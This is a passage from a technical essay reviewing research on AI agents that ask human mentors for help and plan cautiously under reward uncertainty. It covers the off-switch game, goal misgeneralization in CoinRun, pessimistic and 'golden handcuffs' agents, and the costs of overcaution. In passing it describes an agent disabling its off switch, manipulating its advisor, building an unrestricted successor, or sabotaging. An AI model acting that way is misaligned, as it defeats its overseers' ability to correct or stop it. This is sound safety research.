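The gain from asking also falls very quickly as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose the delivery robot's best guess for a stretch of ground is 1. If the standard deviation is 1, as for terrain that nobody has rated, such as water, asking someone who never errs gains 0.083. If it is 0.20, as for grass after 25 ratings, the gain is about 0.00000001. A small penalty for asking would therefore still let the robot ask about water, but almost any penalty would stop it from asking about grass.

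Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the person send the machine messages about their preferences, with a cost for each message. It again finds that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

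### Guarantees when mistakes are permanent

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a robot in operation makes thousands, and small risks add up. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the robot has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent observes an input, such as a description of the ground ahead, and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy and shows what it would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The payoff of each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality one sees only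 whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

The agent can use an answer again only if answers carry over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, and π(x) is what the mentor does there, then

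|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

When the agent is in situation x, following the advice the mentor gave in situation x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret approaches 1 for any agent whose rate of asking for help shrinks to zero. If the mentor is perfectly safe, this means near-certain disaster. Their proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, with the greatest risk in the middle. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

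With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, no single mistake has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing disaster. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes around 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding disaster is about 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such cases, the agent must know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. For example, the agent might know that the mentor crosses puddles shallower than some depth and goes round deeper ones. This class of policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it crosses the deeper of two puddles and avoids the shallower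 one. The class in the impossibility proof has a VC dimension as large as the number of sections.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no small group of situations is too likely to come up. Without smoothness, an adversary could keep presenting puddles of exactly the depth the agent is least sure about, so the guarantee requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

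The algorithm combines two rules for when the agent asks its mentor for help. Under the first, the agent asks at random moments. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Under the second, the agent asks before acting unless the mentor took the same action when asked in a similar enough situation. This limits how bad each mistake can be.

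Suppose the robot has asked about a puddle 10 centimetres deep, which the mentor crossed, and one 50 centimetres deep, which the mentor went round. If it counts any depth within 5 centimetres of an earlier one as familiar, it can cross a 12-centimetre puddle without asking. If it proposes to cross a 29-centimetre puddle, it asks first, because the closest in depth that the mentor crossed is 19 centimetres shallower.

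*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof and extends the result to agents that also need to earn reward. It starts with an example of two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee it a good outcome.

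Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent that has gone through the bad door then counts as a success, because every action from there is equally poor. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each runs separately from the same starting state. It splits the difference into reward lost by being in worse states and reward lost by choosing worse actions in them, and proves that the total is at most T + 1 times the regret from the catastrophe problem. If that regret shrinks towards zero, so does the average loss of reward per step.

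The bounds depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the total added risk of catastrophe are both T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one dimension and a hundred million steps, both are about 1 per cent. With ten dimensions and the same number of steps, the agent asks on 43 per cent of them, and it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring that down to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it does not have to ask for help across the whole space of situations.

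These results also imply that an agent can become self-sufficient even if it never meets the same situation twice, as long as all situations lie within a fixed range. It eventually has an answer from a similar earlier situation for almost every new one. The bound on the number of questions grows with the range raised to the power n, so if the range keeps expanding, the agent may have to keep asking.

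The guarantee also requires the agent to measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. If the delivery robot's camera registers water as grass, the robot measures zero distance between a pond and a lawn and does not ask for help. Advice about lawns can be disastrous at ponds, so local generalization is false for that camera and the theorem no longer applies.

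### Delegating to an advisor

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar guarantee using Bayesian inference instead of distances. At any moment, the agent can let an advisor choose the action and observe what the advisor does. The agent doesn't know the environment or the reward function, but it has a prior over a countable set of possibilities that includes the true one. It delegates when acting alone could lose too much value in the long run, given what it still considers possible. Kosoy proves that such an agent obtains most of the available value as its planning horizon grows.

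The proof relies on the strong assumption that the advisor knows both the environment and the reward. Some such knowledge is necessary. If an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and the two look identical beforehand, an agent with no better information cannot do well in both. Kosoy also covers an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment. The agent then ends up doing about as well as anyone could with those beliefs, provided that its prior treats them as well calibrated.

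The advisor may make mistakes, but its reliability has to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the length of the planning horizon. A reader's comment on the essay explains the exponent. An agent that delegates more readily loses less by acting alone but more through the advisor's errors. The best compromise allows up to about t^(2/3) delegations, each causing a loss inversely proportional to the advisor's reliability. Over a million steps, that means up to about 10,000 delegations, so the reliability must be well above 10,000 to keep the total loss small.

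Kosoy measures reliability against the value of the whole horizon, of which one step is a tiny part, so this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. An advisor who follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β meets it when reward depends only on the latest action and observation.

The advisor can also become "corrupt", for instance because the agent manipulates it or someone tampers with the channel between them. The proof handles this by assuming that the advisor avoids corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing forever after it occurred. Kosoy calls this assumption much too strong, since an agent that has already learned a good deal might detect the corruption and carry on without the advisor. The theorem does not cover an advisor who accepts small risks of being misled, as real people do all the time.

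Plaut and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 version of Kosoy's approach. That version requires finite lists of states and hypotheses, and the agent has to compute a posterior, which is seldom feasible. But the agent can outperform its mentor. It approaches the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, whereas the distance-based agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's level. The next section covers pessimistic agents, which also rely on mentors, along with other cautious methods.

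### An agent that asked too late

All of these guarantees assume that the agent can tell when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a trained network can. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

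The mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor supplied the action for that step. Each run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 if it didn't. The researchers ran every method on 1,000 levels at many rates of asking.

Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They measured this uncertainty by, for instance, the probability of the agent's most likely action or the entropy of its probability distribution over actions. The researchers set the thresholds for asking from training levels. An agent with its threshold at the 20th percentile asked on about 20 per cent of the steps.

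All five methods did better than never asking, and all did about equally well. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked after running past the coin, when it reached the far right wall where the coin should have been.

The agent's confidence measured how sure it was of its next move. Running right had always worked in training, so a misplaced coin did not make that move seem doubtful. The network did not keep "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" as separate hypotheses about the reward. A reward learner that did so would have assigned them equal probability after training, and would therefore have had a reason to ask for help when it reached the coin.

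Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a method that learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags the ones that differ. It did barely better than the five uncertainty measures when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels, and it did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the images. But even then, the agent's requests for help were unrelated to whether the coin was in view, and the method did only as well as asking at random, which itself clearly beat all five uncertainty measures.

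Random asking probably did well because it spread requests over the whole level. An agent that asks on one step in ten has a 65 per cent chance of asking at least once in any ten steps, so it usually gets some help before it passes the coin. This suits a game where help is useful at many moments, but if one particular step is fatal, the agent has only a one in ten chance of asking at that step.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more help-seeking policies directly on the test levels, which would not be possible for a deployed agent. Both far outperformed the other methods and even the mentor playing alone. The policy that received the raw images asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the original agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin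 in view and 13.4 per cent without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the original agent did not represent the coin. Running right was enough to succeed in training, so the agent didn't need to detect the coin. The robot whose camera registers water as grass has the same problem, but here the blind spot came from training rather than from a designer's choice.

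### Asking across nineteen environments

The CoinRun experiment used one game and a shift that the researchers chose because they knew it caused trouble. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reports a much broader test. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, tests how well agents decide when to yield control and when to request it back. The team compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including simple grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies.

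In each environment, a novice agent had mastered the training tasks but faced different ones in the test, where it could hand control to an expert at any step. The researchers had to choose the rule for when to hand over control without access to the expert or the test tasks. They penalized the agent for each step of expert control and averaged the results over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, an agent that left every step to the expert earned roughly zero reward.

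Choosing a threshold was difficult because the novice did not need help in training. Danesh and colleagues solved this by training a weaker novice on a few of the tasks, letting the real novice act as the expert, and picking the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the real novice will do in the test, and the researchers left out environments where they could not make the weaker novice resemble the real novice in the test closely enough.

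No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, was among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Measures of the novice's uncertainty about its next action significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mostly games and robot tasks. The ranking reversed in CoinRun, so neither signal is reliable across different kinds of shift. Danesh and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about actions works when the shift mainly affects how the novice behaves, but less well when it mainly affects how the environment looks.

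They also investigated what limited the methods. Replacing the simulated tuning with tuning on the real test made little difference in most environments. Using richer rules, trained on the test tasks, improved results substantially in 10 of the 19. These rules usually did better when they received the raw observations as well as the novice's internal signals. That agrees with the coin result, since a policy that receives only the novice's representations lacks any information they leave out.

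The experts in both studies were computer programs that were always available and good at the test tasks. People are slower and sometimes wrong, and the off-switch calculation shows how much their errors can matter.

### Asking about what an answer would change

Some agents decide whether to ask for help by estimating how much an answer would improve their current choice. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes an early version for rewards. The robot keeps a posterior over reward functions while it operates. Before each action, it calculates how much its expected return would improve if a person compared various pairs of actions, and it asks the best question if the improvement exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 in the off-switch example, it would ask about the novel action, where an answer would raise its expected return by 0.5,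 but not about the familiar one.

In one illustration, a car is stuck behind a slower one and cannot move further left. An aggressive driver would want it to overtake on the right, and a cautious one would want it to slow down. The car asks for help because it is uncertain which kind of driver it has and the two actions lead to quite different results.

Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people, who each answered questions from a simulated car over five drives per method. In one comparison method, the car asked whenever the value of its best action was uncertain, and in the other it asked at random.

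| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Agreement that questions came at important points (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertainty method's questions were repeats. The method's level of uncertainty determined when people were asked for help, but the question was always to compare its two best actions, whether or not the answer would reduce that uncertainty. The car stayed further from people's preferred speeds than it did with random questions.

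The value-based method makes two simplifying assumptions. It treats each question as the last one, which overstates the value of asking now if the car could ask later. It also scores actions as if the car will know the true reward from the next step on, which understates the risk of acting now. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel. The method also needs an immediate answer, which a driver in city traffic may be unable to give. The study did not test novelty in the sense used here, because the car had trained on a range of driving preferences and only had to find out which one applied.

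In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) applied the same idea to an agent advised by a language model. They argue that novelty alone is a poor reason to ask for advice, because every plausible estimate may favour the same action in an unfamiliar state, while the choice between two very different actions in a familiar state may depend on a small remaining doubt.

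The agent moved through a simulated grid world and could ask one of two small language models which action to take. On one of two tasks, deciding whether to ask based on the predicted value of the advice raised the agent's return by about 0.03 over never asking. This agent made about 80 requests, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain did worse than one that never asked, because it was uncertain in nearly every state and kept following poor advice over its own improving policy. This corresponds to an off-switch game in which the advisor errs too often for most questions to be worth asking.

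However, the value-based agent's gain seems to have come mostly from asking rarely, since it did not clearly choose better moments to ask. With the same number of requests, it beat random timing for only one model on one task, and it never beat an agent that made its requests early. On the second task, the advice brought no measurable benefit, yet the agent still asked for it about 60 times.

In that experiment, the language model gives the advice. A language-model agent working for a user would instead need to seek it, and neither this study nor the game and driving experiments measured whether such an agent asks a clarifying question when its instructions don't cover the case. Good results in one role would not necessarily carry over to the other. For example, a user might tell an agent to delete old files from a shared folder, forgetting that some belong to a colleague. The agent could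 have high confidence in every command it types, much as the CoinRun agent did in running right, and never ask whose files they are.

Such an agent could be tested on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the instructions leave out something important. The test would record whether the agent asks about the missing point before its first irreversible step, and how often it asks when nothing is missing. This would be better than counting questions, because an agent that asks for permission before every command would score highly on a count without having noticed the colleague's files.

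## Acting cautiously when the reward is unknown

An agent in an unfamiliar situation often has nobody to ask. For example, a delivery robot with no signal might reach its first pond and have to choose between crossing it and taking a longer way round. If the robot simply maximises expected reward, its uncertainty doesn't affect the choice because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it is in effect planning with the average reward function. An agent that is meant to be careful about what it doesn't know therefore needs a different rule.

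### Three cautious rules

A cautious agent can score an option by its mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation, often two. It can also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the option's average value over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10 per cent. A third method is to plan for the worst case over a plausible set of reward functions. The agent collects the most probable of them until together they cover, say, more than 95 per cent of its posterior, then scores the option by the lowest value any of them gives it.

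If the agent's estimate has a normal distribution, the rules give an option nearly the same score, at 2, 1.75 and 1.96 standard deviations below its mean. They can differ a lot when the distribution is lopsided, as in these invented cases, where doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Novel action | Familiar action | Possible windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | +1 (90%) or −5 (10%) | +1 (99.9%) or −5 (0.1%) | +1 (90%) or +21 (10%) |
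| Mean | 0.4 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | −3.2 | 0.61 | −9 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Worst case over a 95% set | −5 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the mean takes all three actions. An agent using any of the cautious rules takes the familiar action and rejects the novel one. But subtracting standard deviations also makes it reject the windfall, even though the windfall is worth at least +1, because unusually high possible rewards increase the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do.

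Under the worst-case rule, a small change in probability can change an action's score abruptly. If the chance of −5 is 5.1 per cent, the action scores −5. If the chance is 4.9 per cent, the rule excludes the bad reward function and the action scores +1. The CVaR score changes gradually, and is −1.9 at 4.9 per cent.

### One unknown tile

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the first rule on a small grid. The learner knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except one between the bottom right corner and the goal. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It then sees one demonstration, which leaves open whether the better route from the corner crosses the tile or goes round it.

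After the demonstration, the learner's mean estimate is 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going round, so it crosses if it maximises the mean. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the learner goes round.

The drop of 5.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.65 for the value of crossing. If the learner subtracted only one standard deviation, crossing would score about 5.35 and the learner would still cross. It crosses only if it subtracts less than about 1.06 standard deviations. The demonstration doesn't determine how many it should subtract, so the designer has to choose.

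### Caution in a hundred gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues also compared ordinary and cautious policies on the 100 random gridworlds from their calibration test, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. Under each method's own posterior, the ordinary policy maximises the mean and the cautious policy maximises CVaR for the worst 10 per cent. True reward is scaled from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible policy. The last two columns evaluate every policy on ValueWalk's posterior, which again served as the reference.

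| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, ordinary | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, ordinary | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, ordinary | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution barely helped QVIRL. Its score in the worst 10 per cent of cases rose by 0.7, well within the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, while its posterior average fell by nearly 17 points. Its true reward fell by 3.9, which is also not a clear difference. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in the tails than around the mean. A CVaR policy depends almost entirely on the tail, so a posterior that is accurate enough for ordinary planning can still be too rough for cautious planning.

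AVRIL gained far more from caution. Its ordinary policy did worse than random behaviour, and its cautious policy reached 36.7. That is still only about half of what the other methods earned without caution, so a better posterior improved results more than a more cautious rule did.

The truly optimal policy looks poor to the learner because it relies on facts the learner has no evidence for. Suppose a square that no demonstration reached is really worth +2 per step. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in these gridworlds, staying there forever is worth 20 points, so the optimal policy might go straight to it. The learner's prior gives every square a mean of −1. If it has no evidence about this square, it values the same plan at −10, and much lower in the worst 10 per cent of cases. The learner's estimate is reasonable, since most squares it knows nothing about are not worth +2. But a cautious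 agent will reject the best available plan whenever that plan passes through squares it has no evidence about.

### A stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies cautious planning to a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an engineer is likely to write a particular reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w̃ is the list of weights she wrote and w is what she really wants, then

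P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment. The entry for lava in φ̃ is zero because Alice's training environment contains none, so the posterior for the lava weight stays at the prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld they call Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. In the test map, 5 per cent of the ground was lava, and they counted how many runs touched it. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava in its path, while one that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst case generally went round it.

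In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training. In the test, one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target, and the other gave it the same reading as grass. The written reward happened to use one sensor, but a reward using the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore headed for the real target, which both sensors identified correctly.

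In the hardest versions, the robot had no feature for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers, with a different distribution for each terrain, and the designer fitted her reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. When the reward was a weighted sum of the raw numbers, the robot still avoided lava, because some weights that fitted the training terrains just as well gave lava a low value. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target, and the labels discarded much of the information that could have made the robot unsure.

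### Compared with what?

Planning for the worst case needs a reference point, because the choice of reference point can change the plan. Suppose a robot considers two reward functions plausible. Under the first, a path is worth 5 and a lawn 6. Under the second, the path is worth 2 and the lawn 1. The worst cases are 2 for the path and 1 for the lawn, so the robot takes the path. If we instead measure rewards relative to the lawn, the lawn is worth 0 under both functions, and the path is worth −1 under the first and +1 under the second. The worst case for the path is now −1, so the robot takes the lawn, even though the ranking under each function is unchanged. An agent that maximises the mean would be indifferent in both cases.

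Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the starting state is always worth 0, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average behaviour from training is worth 0, the robot tries to repeat what it would have done in training. The third option was to compare each route with all the other available routes. Using the training average worked best in Lavaland, which they attribute to the test maps being much like the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case. Staying still, for example, would be a poor default for a robot on a level crossing.

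They also had to decide whether to take the worst case once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose one plausible reward function gives water −5 and sand +3, and another gives water +3 and sand −5. A route with one step on each is worth −2 under both. Taking the worst case at each step gives −10, a total that neither reward function gives the route. A robot choosing between this route and a road worth −3 would cross the water and sand if it took the worst case for the whole route, but would take the road if it took the worst case at each step.

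Step-by-step planning was nevertheless much more robust. The robot works from a limited sample of reward functions, and planning over whole routes requires one sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. If each terrain looks bad in one sample in ten, independently of the others, only one sample in a thousand makes three given terrains all look bad. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists the same options: taking the worst case per state, taking it per trajectory, or comparing with baseline features.

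### Driving round mud

Ellis and colleagues wanted a single cautious reward function that their vehicle could compute before setting out. Their method, RABRL, gives a terrain the lowest possible weight, −2, if the uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the terrain gets its average weight under the posterior.

They tested the resulting weights five times on each of three routes where the vehicle could meet mud, which the demonstrations had not included. The baseline is the model that keeps only the best estimate.

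| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the trip in mud, baseline | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Share in mud, RABRL with uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Share in mud, RABRL with informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, baseline | 327 | 267 | 465 |
| Path length, RABRL with uniform prior | 336 | 436 | 455 |
| Path length, RABRL with informed prior | 343 | 431 | 493 |

On the second route, avoiding mud made the trip about 60 per cent longer. On the third, the vehicle with the uniform prior avoided mud entirely and took a slightly shorter path than the baseline.

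These results provide little evidence about the cautious part of the method, because it seems never to have been used. The threshold was 0.99 and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior, so mud got its average weight of −0.687. Nearly all of that average came from the prior. With the threshold at 0.95, the cautious rule would have applied to both mud and grass, giving each a weight of −2. The vehicle would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud. Ellis and colleagues take this as a sign that an informed prior is important.

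### A pessimist with a mentor

The agents described so far plan with a known list of terrains or states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent in a world that may never repeat itself. The agent receives a numerical reward after every action, but is uncertain how the world works, including which actions lead to which rewards. It keeps a posterior over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far.

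At each step, the agent takes its most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, say 95 per cent, and picks the policy whose worst expected return among them is highest. This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor. To decide whether to hand over control, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. If the mentor's expected return under those models exceeds the agent's worst-case expected return by more than a random margin, the mentor picks the next action. The mentor also takes over if the agent's worst-case expected return is zero.

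The main theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the robot driving into a reservoir. One of the agent's world-models matches the real world exactly until the robot drives into a reservoir, then gives zero reward forever. Until that happens, this model and the true one predict everything equally well, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities. For the same reason, the robot could not learn from right-handed diners where to put a left-handed guest's fork. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the bad model stays in its plausible set. Any plan that involves driving into the reservoir then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

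Write b for the share of the posterior that the agent considers, w for the prior probability of the true world-model, and c for the probability of the bad model relative to the true one. Then, with probability at least

1 − (1 − b)/(cw)

the agent never causes the event for the first time. Suppose w is 0.5 and the bad model starts out a thousand times less probable than the true one. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, the agent has to consider 99.9995 per cent of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of the true model.

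Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even know how to. The mentor has to avoid causing a catastrophe but does not have to recognise one. The theorem does require that the agent's models include the true world, that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum, and that a program could detect the event within the computing limits that define the set of models.

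Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected return is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that its chance of handing over control shrinks to zero. They give no rate for either. Computing the posterior is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns a half. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer watching the choices will therefore eventually become 99 per cent sure that they don't come from a fair coin. This would probably never happen if the mentor made all the choices.

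This is consistent with the theorem, even though the observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, because the theorem only implies that the agent is unlikely to take the last step. The agent can build up a long run of evidence and leave the mentor to make the choice that makes the observer certain. In more serious cases, a mentor who takes over just before an unprecedented event has to recognize the danger, or be lucky, to avoid causing it.

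### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar behaviour from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it to −L.

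A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent would otherwise get the maximum reward of 1 forever, the mentor takes over when the agent assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to rewards being −L from now on. That threshold is about 2 per cent when L is 100 and about 0.02 per cent when L is 10,000.

Mentors also take over for periods that start at random, so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, the chance that a period starts is t^(−1/3), and each period lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, mentors are in control about 19 per cent of the time around step one million and about 3 per cent around step one billion.

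The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs behave exactly like the real world until a certain event happens, and then give a reward of −L forever. The shorter the description of the event, the more weight these programs have. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is a constant.

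Each additional bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it, and a large L weakens the performance guarantee. The guarantee limits the agent's total squared shortfall relative to its best mentor over T steps, and one of its terms is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L at only 1,000, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent could perform much better than this, because the bound covers the worst case.

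The number of times the agent needs rescuing is also limited. Over its lifetime, its expected value falls to −1 or below on an average of at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps, where w is again the prior probability of the true environment. With L at 100, γ at 0.9 and w at one in a million, the limit is about 13,800 steps. This guarantee holds even if the world keeps changing, because a history contains only a limited number of moments that a short program can single out as new.

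Compared with Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one has a simpler rule for calling a mentor, can learn from several mentors, and has a known rate of catching up with the best of them. Its safety bound also doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. But no computer can run the agent exactly, and the guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

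They also acknowledge that the agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires better performance than any mentor can achieve, and a short program could detect that outcome, the agent will avoid it just as it avoids a catastrophe.

### Pessimism in training language models

Developers can apply the worst-case rule to a chat assistant by training several reward models and scoring each response by the lowest score it gets. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an odd one −1, 4 and 5. The odd answer has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.0, but its lowest score is −1, so training on the lowest score favours the ordinary answer. Ebtekar and Cohen cite the 2023 ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues, described earlier, as an example of this approach. The four-option problem of Zhu and colleagues gives it some theoretical support,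 since marking down poorly covered options worked there and trusting the best estimate did not.

As with other uses of an ensemble, taking the lowest score does not protect against a mistake that all the models share. It also penalises an excellent but unusual answer if one of the three models was not trained on anything like it.

Another approach is to maximise reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy, so that the system avoids anything the human would never do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell propose this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which Ebtekar and Cohen summarise. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is ln 10, or about 2.3, if the system always gives an answer that a person would give one time in ten. The divergence rises to about 13.8 for an answer that a person would give one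 time in a million, and it is infinite for one that nobody would ever give.

The penalty depends on how rarely people give an answer, not on how bad the answer is, so a brilliant and unusual proof is penalized as much as equally unusual sabotage. The developer also has to estimate how likely a person would be to give each answer, and for requests unlike any in the demonstrations, this estimate can be as uncertain as the reward.

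Golden Handcuffs is a theoretical proposal. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and they say experiments are needed to show whether the trade-off between performance and safety can suit real tasks. They are hopeful that developers could adapt existing machine-learning techniques, partly because neural networks seem to share the agent's bias towards simple explanations. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who trained neural networks to be pessimistic in a different context. None of this is evidence that a current chat assistant would become more careful in unfamiliar situations without becoming less useful in them.

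### The price of refusing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would drive around a giant pot of gold just as it would around lava. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme caution, in the form of planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

If the agent's posterior is accurate, a cautious rule can lower its average reward but never raise it. Suppose the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0. An ordinary agent already refuses any action with a negative mean, so caution changes the decision only when the action has a positive mean. In the first table, the novel action has a mean of 0.4, so an agent that refuses a hundred such actions gives up 40 points on average. If the bad outcome were worth −50 instead of −5, the mean would be −4.1, and the agent would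 refuse without a cautious rule.

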